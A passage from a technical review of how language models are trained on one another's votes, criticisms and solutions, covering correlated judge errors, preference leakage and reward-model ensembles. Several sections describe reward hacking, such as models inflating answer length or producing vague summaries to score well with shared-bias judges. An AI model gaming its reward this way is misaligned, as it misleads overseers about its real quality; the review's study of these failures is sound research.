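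Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model's peers are better than the model itself at identifying its good answers. They had each model choose among another's samples by picking the one to which it assigned the highest probability. In most cases, the model that chose best was not the one that wrote the samples. But with three models, this would happen two times in three by chance, which weakens the evidence that peers choose better.

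Their theory assumes most of what it sets out to show. It represents the quality of the group's signal as a number that starts above every model's ability and can only rise, and each model's ability rises towards it. The equations therefore imply that any pool with some initial ability eventually reaches perfect accuracy. They have no term for errors that the models share, so they can't be used to predict when the method would fail.

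### Answers that cannot be matched

Voting requires an automatic way to tell whether answers are the same. This is possible for code even when no two programs look alike. Liu ran programs from four models on the same inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. On the 147 of 164 problems where all four agreed, the program passed the separate tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% on the other 17.

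An essay or a piece of advice has no final answer on which models can vote. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* proposes rewarding such text by the average log-probability that a separate model gives to each token, which requires no votes or scores. The idea is that another competent model will give good responses high probability. The reward works for any text, and the writing model can't raise it merely by agreeing with itself. But dull or conventional responses also get high probability, as do mistakes that both models would make, so for open-ended writing this reward could favour the typical response over the best one.

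## Peers give written criticism or pass on solutions that were checked

A score or a vote can show that a model's answer was poor, but not what to change. A peer can explain what to change in a written criticism, or pass on its own solution if it has one. Most of the methods in this section use an outside check, such as an answer key or a program that tests the result, to judge whether the help was any good, so the peer doesn't decide whether the final answer counts as correct. With these methods, a confident but mistaken peer can still mislead another model briefly, but its mistake can't become the pseudo-label, as it can in a vote.

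An early version of the idea had no such check. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) had one model write an answer, a second suggest improvements and the first revise. With Llama-3.1-8B writing and Gemma-2-9B reviewing, GPT-4o preferred the revised answers to Llama's unreviewed ones on 71.8% of 500 prompts, and to Gemma's on 73.8%. The researchers built a preference dataset from the revisions but left training a model on it to future work, so these win rates measure revision with a reviewer, not training.

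Models got much of the benefit from reviewing their own answers. When Llama did this, the two win rates were 65.8% and 65.6%. Against GPT-4o's answers, Llama won 39.2% of comparisons without a review, 47.8% after reviewing itself and 49.0% after Gemma's review. Gemma did better after reviewing itself than after Llama's review. GPT-4o also preferred Gemma's unreviewed answers to Llama's two times in three, so the more useful reviewer was the stronger model.

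### Judging a criticism by its effect

In ACC-Collab, a 2025 method by Estornell and colleagues, one model (the actor) answers a question, another (the critic) comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The method counts a criticism as good if the revised answers tend to be right, regardless of how the criticism reads, because a criticism that sounds sensible can still mislead the actor.

In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule on multiple-choice questions. They generate three criticisms of each answer from the actor. For the first, they prompt the critic for brief details that would improve the answer. For the second, they prompt for details that support the correct option, and for the third, details that support a wrong one. The actor then revises its answer ten times after each criticism, and a program counts how many revisions match the answer key.

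The program first compares the criticism steered towards the right option with the ordinary one. If the first leads to at least six more correct revisions out of ten, the two become a preference pair. If not, the program compares the ordinary criticism with the one steered towards a wrong option, using the same threshold. If neither gap is large enough, it discards the case. Three invented cases show how this works:

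| Correct revisions after the ordinary criticism | After the one steered right | After the one steered wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Steered right chosen, ordinary rejected |
| 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Ordinary chosen, steered wrong rejected |
| 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Discarded |

The threshold keeps most random errors out of the labels. If two criticisms were equally useful and the actor was right half the time after each, the first would lead to at least six more correct answers than the second in only about 0.6% of cases. The threshold also makes the dataset small, with between 276 and 2,223 pairs for each critic.

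The critic trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen criticism. The actor trains second, because its pairs depend on what the trained critic will write. The program rates each of the actor's first answers by how often the revision is correct after the critic comments, and keeps pairs whose ratings differ by at least the minimum used for the critic's pairs. An answer can therefore be rated highly because it is right or because it is easy to correct.

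The training signal comes entirely from the answer key, which is used to choose the option each steered criticism supports and to score every revision. Neither model sees the key at test time. A critic can also do well under this rule by just naming the right option, and the revision prompt makes this easy because it introduces the criticism as another person's answer to the question. The critic may therefore be learning partly to answer questions rather than to criticise answers.

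### What the critic's training adds

SEPAL trains three actor–critic teams from the same base model. One team derives the answer directly, one grounds it in evidence, and one solves the question again to verify the answer. Each team revises its answer four times without seeing the others' work, and a majority vote decides among the three final answers. Ren and colleagues tested five base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions. The table gives the average over all five models.

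| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer, no critic | 71.7 |
| Untrained actor and critic | 73.5 |
| One trained team (ACC-Collab) | 74.5 |
| Three trained teams and a vote (SEPAL) | 76.3 |

One trained team scored about a point higher than an untrained actor and critic. Going from one team to three added 1.8 points, and SEPAL beat the single team in 24 of 25 comparisons. But three teams also generate three times as much text, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the two at equal compute. Running the single trained team three times and taking a vote would show whether the different roles matter.

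Their other tests support the same conclusion. With the fully trained actors, the four revisions raised accuracy from 72.6% to 76.3%, and the first revision accounted for 89% of that gain. An untrained critic was nearly as useful as a trained one. It added 3.4 points to the accuracy of actors that had learned only their roles, and replacing it with a trained critic added another 0.57. Training the actor on its own preference pairs then added 0.01.

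So most of the gain came from revising the answer. The experiments don't show how much of that was due to the critic, because the actor received a criticism in every version with revisions. A version in which the actor reread its own answer without criticism would help separate the two effects. Revision also introduced some errors. After the first round, 6.5% of the final votes had changed from wrong to right, and 3.2% from right to wrong.

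### A critic that can't tell right from wrong

The damage suggests that a critic must be able to recognise whether an answer is right and give useful advice when it isn't. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a critic based only on the revised answer improves its advice much more than its ability to judge whether an answer is right.

The critic was trained by reinforcement learning while the actor stayed fixed. One version gave the critic a reward of 1 whenever the revised answer was correct. That critic became too cautious, learning to leave correct answers alone but getting little better at fixing wrong ones. Another version gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong. That critic fixed more mistakes but didn't learn to protect correct answers. Each critic got better at judging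 one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

Suppose, for example, that the actor starts with 75% of its answers right. A critic that approves everything leaves accuracy at 75%. If another critic rejects everything, and the actor responds by fixing 30% of its wrong answers and spoiling 10% of its right ones, accuracy is again 75%, so the first reward is the same for both critics. The second reward averages 0.15 for approving everything and 0.21 for rejecting everything, so it favours constant rejection. A critic that approved the right answers and rejected the wrong ones would raise accuracy to 82.5%, but neither reward directly depends on making that distinction.

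Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key, whatever the actor does next. In the second, it gets a reward for a correct revision and a smaller one for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The paper gives the weight on the verdict as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, though results barely changed for weights close to 0.9.

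The main results use Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward the critic based only on the actor's revised answer. The first three columns give the actor's accuracy after revision on sets of maths problems, and the last shows how often the critic correctly judged the original MATH answer.

| Critic (all figures in %) | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
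|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Trained to imitate sample criticisms | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Retroformer | 52.3 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 9.0 points over having no critic, and the average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. The critic's verdicts improved much more, and the older critics judged answers poorly. On GSM8K, Retroformer's critic gave the right verdict 77.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for approving every answer.

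Both stages helped. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH was 48.6% with both stages, 47.6% without the first and 45.9% without the second. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.3% and left the critic's verdicts less accurate than they had been after the first stage. A second round of both stages raised accuracy to 51.0%.

Critique-RL, like SEPAL, starts the actor and critic from the same base model, so its results are weak evidence on whether a *different* model makes a better critic, but they help show whether a separate critic is worth having. In the closest comparison with self-feedback, Critique-RL reached 58.4% on MATH, only 1.9 points more than the 56.5% reached by SCoRe, which trains one model to correct itself.

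Training the actor directly on correct answers gave 49.8%, and a vote over twelve of its answers gave 56.8%. Xi and colleagues take this as evidence that a critic is a more efficient use of computation than extra samples. But the baseline looks weak, since the same base model reached 73.1% on MATH-500 with self-voting in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

The gains also shrink when the actor is stronger. A 7-billion-parameter critic raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%, or about six more problems. With a reasoning model from DeepSeek as the actor, accuracy on a harder set of science and maths questions rose from 21.6% to 30.4%. A critic trained only by imitation reached 29.8%, so the two-stage training added only 0.6 percentage points.

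### Sharing solutions while a program checks them

A peer that has solved a problem can share its solution instead of writing criticism. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models this way on competition maths. The main pair was a maths specialist, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a general model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each model wrote five solutions to every problem, a program checked the final answers against the answer key, and both models trained with GRPO. The researchers compared three things the models could share.

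Suppose the learner's five solutions are all wrong, while three of its peer's five are right. Under ordinary GRPO, the learner's rewards are all the same, so it learns nothing from the problem. The three forms of sharing change this in different ways:

- **Whole answers.** All ten solutions go into one group, with a mean reward of 0.3. Each right solution gets an advantage of +1.53 and each wrong one −0.65, and the learner trains on all ten.
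- **Reward statistics.** The learner trains only on its own five solutions, but the peer's rewards help set the average. Its wrong solutions now count as below average and become less likely, though nothing shows it what a right one looks like.
- **One verified solution.** The learner trains on its own solutions as usual and also imitates one of the peer's correct solutions, with a tenth of the weight of the main loss. This happens only if the learner has no correct solution and the peer has at least one.

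Sharing one verified solution worked best. Training alone improved accuracy by 16.9% for the specialist and 21.5% for the general model, and sharing raised those gains to 17.9% and 25.3%. Sharing therefore accounts for about 6% of the specialist's total gain and 15% of the general model's. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the specialist's small extra gain from sharing could be chance.

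Sharing reward statistics worked as well as training alone, or slightly better, for most of the run. Random changes to the average made results worse, so the peer's rewards carried some useful information.

Sharing whole answers sometimes helped the stronger model but hurt the weaker one, and average accuracy fell. The problem is that GRPO is designed for a model learning from its own text. When the text comes from another model, the update has to multiply each token's contribution by the learner's probability for that token divided by the writer's. If the peer gave a useful step a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.05, the ratio is 0.1, so the step the learner most needs has little effect on the update. If the probabilities are reversed, the ratio is 10, and a few such tokens can dominate the update.

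The method limits the effect of ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but about a fifth of the tokens had ratios outside that range even for these two related models. Liu and colleagues think the weaker model suffered more because the updates pushed it towards solutions too different from anything it would write itself. Results were even worse when they left out the ratio and treated the peer's solutions as the learner's own, with the specialist reaching a final accuracy of 58% instead of 69%.

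Imitating one verified solution avoids most of this because it is rarely used. In a batch of 256 problems, one model imitated a solution on nine and the other on seven. On the rest, each model trained as it would have alone. The extra training text was less than 1% of what the models had generated, but this doesn't count training the peer, which took much more computation.

Sharing can't help with the problems that neither model solved, which were 61 of the 256 in the batch. In a separate sample of 500 problems, each model solved about 65%, and each solved about a quarter of the problems the other had missed.

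Some of that benefit may come from extra attempts rather than from a different model. With a peer, the learner can draw on ten solutions to each problem, while the model trained alone has five. Giving the lone learner ten attempts would be a fairer test. Liu and colleagues instead tested when to share solutions, by training both models separately and then having each imitate the other's correct solutions. The results were 8.1 and 6.9 points worse than GRPO alone. That supports sharing during training, but the later imitation also included problems the learner could already solve and used different training settings.

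They also tried the method on other pools and added six sets of questions on science and common sense. For Llama-3.2-3B paired with Ministral-3B, it beat separate training by 10 to 30 points on several of these sets. These gains are hard to interpret because the program accepted an answer only if it appeared in a special box and matched the key exactly, several models started with low scores under this format, and training lasted only 50 steps. A peer's solution shows the format as well as the reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the learner picking up the format sooner.

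The check is also weaker on multiple-choice questions, because it covers only the final answer. A peer guessing at random among four options would get at least one of its five attempts right 76% of the time. The learner would then imitate a "verified" solution whose reasoning could be nonsense.

### When there is no answer key

Summaries and travel plans have no single right answer, so they need a different kind of outside check. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used fixed scoring formulas as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained pairs of small models to share a job. In one task, one model wrote a short summary of a Reddit post while the other wrote a detailed one. In another, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the program that called it.

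In each round, another set of models, the comparator, does the same task. The formula scores both joint results, and the pair trains with the better one as the chosen response and the worse one as the rejected response. One version uses DPO, and the other uses a reward model, as in RLHF. For the results in the table, the pair's two models work without seeing each other's text, and the comparator is the same size as the pair.

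| | Summaries (score) | Code (% passing) | Function calls (% correct) | Travel plans (% passing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Pair, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Pair, DPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Pair, reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Pair, trained on the formula itself | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |

Preference training with a reward model improved the pair on all four tasks, but DPO made the travel plans much worse. Training directly on the formula's scores did best throughout, which makes sense because a preference records only which result scored higher, not by how much. When one coordinator could see everything, the best preference-trained results reached 65.8% on code and 76.4% on travel. Each was 0.8 points above the best single model, so cooperation added little there.

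The more useful experiment changed only the comparator and still used the formula to label every pair, so any difference came from the comparator's answers, not the judging. Replacing the same-size comparator with the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the DPO results from 58.8% to 65.7% on code, from 15.6% to 22.7% on function calls and from 41.5% to 47.4% on travel. It lowered the DPO score on summaries from 92.9 to 74.6. With the reward model, the stronger comparator made little difference except on summaries, where the score also fell sharply.

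Liu and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to reproduce what a stronger rival does. That fits the results on summaries but not the DPO gains on the other three tasks. The same-size comparator is the same model as the agents, so its success on summaries doesn't show whether a different peer would help. The formula for summaries rewards structure, consistent style and coherence. A jump from 23 to 93 in models with 1.7 billion parameters suggests that they learned to produce those features more than to summarise well.

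Xi and colleagues tested Critique-RL on summaries of news articles, with a reward model as the check. The critic earned rewards for predicting the reward model's score and for advice that raised it. Summaries scored 19.69 on average without a critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained one. Training also reduced the typical error in the critic's own scores from 2.8 points out of ten to 1.0. The same reward model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the critic may have learned to encourage whatever that model scores highly, including any qualities that human readers don't value.

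## Why agreement between models can be wrong, and how training spreads the error

Most peer pools have no answer key, so they use agreement between judges as a proxy for correctness. Even a few mediocre judges can produce good labels together, as long as they rarely make the same mistake on the same item. If they often do, the pool can agree unanimously on a wrong label, and every model in it can then be trained on that label.

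### The arithmetic of a vote

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. But if the judges always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many of them vote.

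Real judges fall somewhere between. A standard way to place them is the effective number of judges,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r},$$

where $N$ is the number of judges and $r$ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $N$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/N$. With correlation $r$, the variance is $\sigma^2(1+(N-1)r)/N$, which is what $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would give.

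Ten judges with $r = 0.77$ count as 10/7.93, or about 1.3, independent judges. Adding more judges adds almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is also about 1.3 here. With $r = 0.39$, the limit is about 2.6.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The 0.39 comes from a real panel of nine models from seven developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A vote among independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%.

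All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independence predicts about 0.02%.

Some of these mistakes are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on. But on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number rose only to 2.7. The number was 2.0 on RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two answers, as they would when labelling a preference pair. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

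The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been settled. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

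That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is scored as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief, so events that nobody could foresee raise the figure. The human range also comes from earlier studies, which used different questions. It's safer to treat 0.77 as a high estimate for one kind of task than as a constant for language models.

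Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong option. They used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. Two models agreed 60% of the time on the first and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we would expect more agreement than random picking produces. The reason for the agreement hardly matters when a pool of models votes, though, because the shared wrong option still gets the votes.

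They also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. Their regression for the first leaderboard predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy, and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above average. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on the other. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

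*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look similar. Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement expected by chance, counted different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounted for the probability each model gave each option. When they sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band, similarity still rose with accuracy.

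The pattern also holds for much newer models and for judges of a different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges that grade an answer against a list of criteria. Three were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text.

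Different models often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 most confident errors, judged by human labels, of one decision model, Jev. The study's three language models repeated Jev's verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. However, many of these errors are disagreements about taste or grading conventions. When several people had rated an item that Jev confidently got wrong, they had usually disagreed with one another too.

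### More alike, but also less often wrong

It doesn't follow that better models share more mistakes in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two things. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

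If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 10.4% of false claims. If the error rates fall to 5% and the correlation rises to 0.6, both accept 3.1%. The models make fewer shared errors, but the shared portion of each model's errors rises from 52% to 62%, so the second model is less useful as a check on the first.

The formula also explains why pairing models from different developers helps less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets, using the models' text answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of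 probe it rose slightly. At an error rate of 20%, the formula gives 9.8% for a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% for 0.26. Lowering both models' error rates to 15% helps more, giving 6.8% with the correlation still at 0.36.

### A consistency check and the mistake it misses

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They take two claims of which exactly one can be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one.

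The check fails when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Each model is consistent, so its verdicts look the same as those of a model that knows the answer. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the text answers, depending on the dataset. The check finds few errors in a model that seldom contradicts itself, even if that model is often wrong.

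A shared bias toward long answers is much like a flip. The judges choose the longer answer every time, regardless of order, so their choices are consistent both across orderings and from one judge to another.

More judges or better statistics won't solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If every judge adds a point to long answers, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give if long answers were one point better. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the panel.

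### One shared error on its way into every model

Training can increase a slight majority for a wrong answer. Mercury is the closest planet to Earth when averaged over time, though many people would say Venus, whose orbit comes nearest to ours. Suppose three models in a pool of four answer Venus 60% of the time, and the fourth does so 25% of the time. The judges receive two answers, one for each planet. Most of the judges lean towards Venus, so that answer scores higher and becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair.

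All four models then train on the pair. With the step size used earlier to illustrate DPO, the log-odds of Venus rise by 0.4 in each model. The three that leaned towards Venus now answer Venus 69% of the time. The dissenter, which was usually right, also gives the wrong answer more often, now 33% of the time. Across the pool, the share of Venus answers rises from 51% to 60%, so the next vote on the question will be less close.

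A mistaken fact like this affects only the prompts where it comes up, but a shared taste can affect every prompt. If a concise answer deserves 7 out of 10 and a padded one deserves 6.5, but every judge adds a point to the padded one for its length, they all prefer it by 7.5 to 7. The same thing happens on prompts about cooking, law and astronomy, so length is the one feature the chosen answers share, and the models learn to write longer answers.

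Choosing the best of many answers strengthens the effect, because the winner tends to be one the judges overrate. If all the candidates were equally good and the panel's errors followed a bell curve, the winner's score would be too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates and by about 2.2 with 45, the number Panel-of-Peers scores for each question. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under similar assumptions, the expected excess grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing from more of them also yields better answers. But errors that the judges share reduce this benefit, and adding judges doesn't remove them. If 40% of the variance of each judge's error is shared, averaging three judges reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can bring it below 40%.

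A judge's bias toward length can strongly affect the model trained on its scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, using a language model to score each answer against a list of criteria. Answers averaged 1,610 characters before training. Training with any one of four judges (two from OpenAI, one from Google and one from DeepSeek) raised the average to between 3,016 and 4,742. In the most extreme case, 97% of answers reached the length limit, compared with 4% before training.

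### What reward model ensembles already showed

This problem arose in RLHF before anyone tuned peer models on one another's judgements. A language model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, producing text that scores well without being good, which is called reward hacking. One defence is to average several reward models in the hope that they have different weaknesses.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the reward models need to be. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. Once a language model had learned to score highly on one of them, their scores for its outputs differed much more, especially between reward models from different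 pretraining runs.

An ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than five from the same run. When the ensemble from different runs was used to pick the best of many summaries, its choice beat the untuned model's summary 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble from a single run and 85.3% for one reward model. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. The improvement is modest, but it clearly comes from the different pretraining runs, because the reward models had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights and in which sample of the same text they were pretrained on.

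Some errors survived even in the better ensemble. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, although in the human preference data about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained them. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging the models' scores did not prevent them.

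Later theory fits this account. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), training on an ensemble with a shared bias still converges, but on the model that best satisfies the biased average. RLCCF's argument for pooling assumes that biases are independent, and it fails in the same way if they are not.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Even when models don't grade their own answers, a judge can still favor models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. After adjusting for each model's true accuracy, all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate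 on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

This may be why Hernandez and colleagues saw almost no difference when they barred models from scoring their own answers. Their three models shared much of their training data, so each model's answers still went to judges that resembled it.

A judge can also favour a model because that model learned from the judge's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two students. The leakage score measures how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of both judges' ratings of that student. If GPT-4o gave its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 40%, GPT-4o's rating would be 20% above the average of 50%. The researchers then replaced the judges,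 or the models that wrote the training answers, with related models.

| Relation between the judge and the author of the training text | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Author had been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same series (for example GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9 |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8 |

Tsai and colleagues relied on these figures when they discussed GPT-4o's role as both teacher and judge. However, the bias was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

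The judges don't seem to recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick these out, they did no better than guessing. The answers do differ detectably, since a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it almost as much.

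The leakage score was 5.2% when the related model only chose between two answers for DPO, compared with 23.6% when the student imitated its text. Training on a model's judgments therefore seems to pass on much less of its preferences than training on its writing. But models in a peer pool usually both judge and write, and they train on one another's text over repeated rounds, so each becomes partly a student of all the others. SPARTA's ten models were related from the start because all were fine-tuned from a single model.

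### When a language model also measures the gain

If a language model grades the final test, it may share the pool's errors and count them as improvements. Kim and colleagues showed how this happens by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake, so models weaker than the grader scored too high, especially those from the same company. Models stronger than the grader scored too low because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own.

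A model can therefore appear to improve by exchanging unusual mistakes for common ones. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before and after peer training, but five of its wrong answers change to wrong answers that the marker would also give, and so scores as correct. Its measured accuracy rises by five points, although its true accuracy is still 60%. Training towards a pool's consensus is likely to produce this kind of change.

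Models can also share mistakes about style. Eisenstein and colleagues first scored their summaries with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller reward models. They then used a separate language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences, which revealed more reward hacking. The larger reward model had overestimated the gains, probably because it had learned the same shortcuts as the smaller ones.

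In a recent example from Liu and colleagues, the best pair of judges raised the medical score to 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. But GPT-4o-mini graded that test and was also one of the two training judges. On GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of about one question. The tests cover different subjects, so the medical gain may still be real, but it needs confirming with a grader that played no part in training.

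Shared taste may also explain part of SPARTA's large lead on the two datasets that Gemini scored, because one of its starting models had been trained on Gemini's answers.

Telling a judge model to be fair does little to reduce its bias. Li and colleagues collected human verdicts comparing answers from GPT-4's students with answers from other models. Against these verdicts, GPT-4's errors favoured its students by 17.8 percentage points, and by 18.3 points when the prompt included a warning. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

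### Why varied pools still help

A pool can still be better than one model, because the models share only some of their errors. On the leaderboard where Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement, two models that were both wrong still chose different answers 40% of the time, and on many other questions only one of them was wrong. The nine judges had an effective number of only 2.2, but that is still more than one.

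Differences between models also helped in training experiments. SPARTA's pool of ten different models beat ten copies of one model, and in Co-RL a weaker model from another developer gave Qwen2.5-7B better labels than its own votes did. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, training the larger model in each pair on the smaller one's labels. The larger model gained more when the two made different mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy. Some of the gain was new knowledge. Training on the smaller model's labels brought the larger model to 42% accuracy on questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one missed even after training on correct answers. However, the smaller models had first learned each task from correct answers, which most peers have not.

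A panel also reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge. In several of these studies the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but finding that judge took labelled data. Someone who picks one judge without labels may well pick a bad one. When Liu and colleagues averaged two judges that had separately led to scores of 0.296 and 0.338, the result was 0.307, which avoided the worse score but did not match the better one.

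### Which remedies the evidence supports

Using models from different developers helps a little, and has little downside if they are equally accurate. But who developed a model is a poor guide to whether its errors are independent. The three most similar pairs among Kohli's judges all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them. It's better to measure the overlap in errors directly, and about 200 labelled items were enough for a stable estimate in Kohli's data.

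The case for excluding judges related to the model that wrote the answer is stronger, at least where one model was trained on another's text. The leakage figures suggest excluding the model itself, any model trained on its answers, and close versions from the same series. The same rule should apply to the model that grades the final test. A pool built from one base model can't follow this rule without using models from outside the pool.

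If someone has identified a shared bias, they can also correct for it directly. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for length while training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Average length fell from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. A penalty works for length because a program can count characters, but researchers can't write one for a false belief they haven't noticed.

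Disagreement between judges is a useful warning. Liu and colleagues removed from training the roughly 5% of answers on which their two judges differed most, and the score rose from 0.307 for the plain average to 0.347, just above the best single judge. Instead of discarding these answers, a developer with some budget for human labels could have people judge them, and one with a program that tests answers could run it on them.

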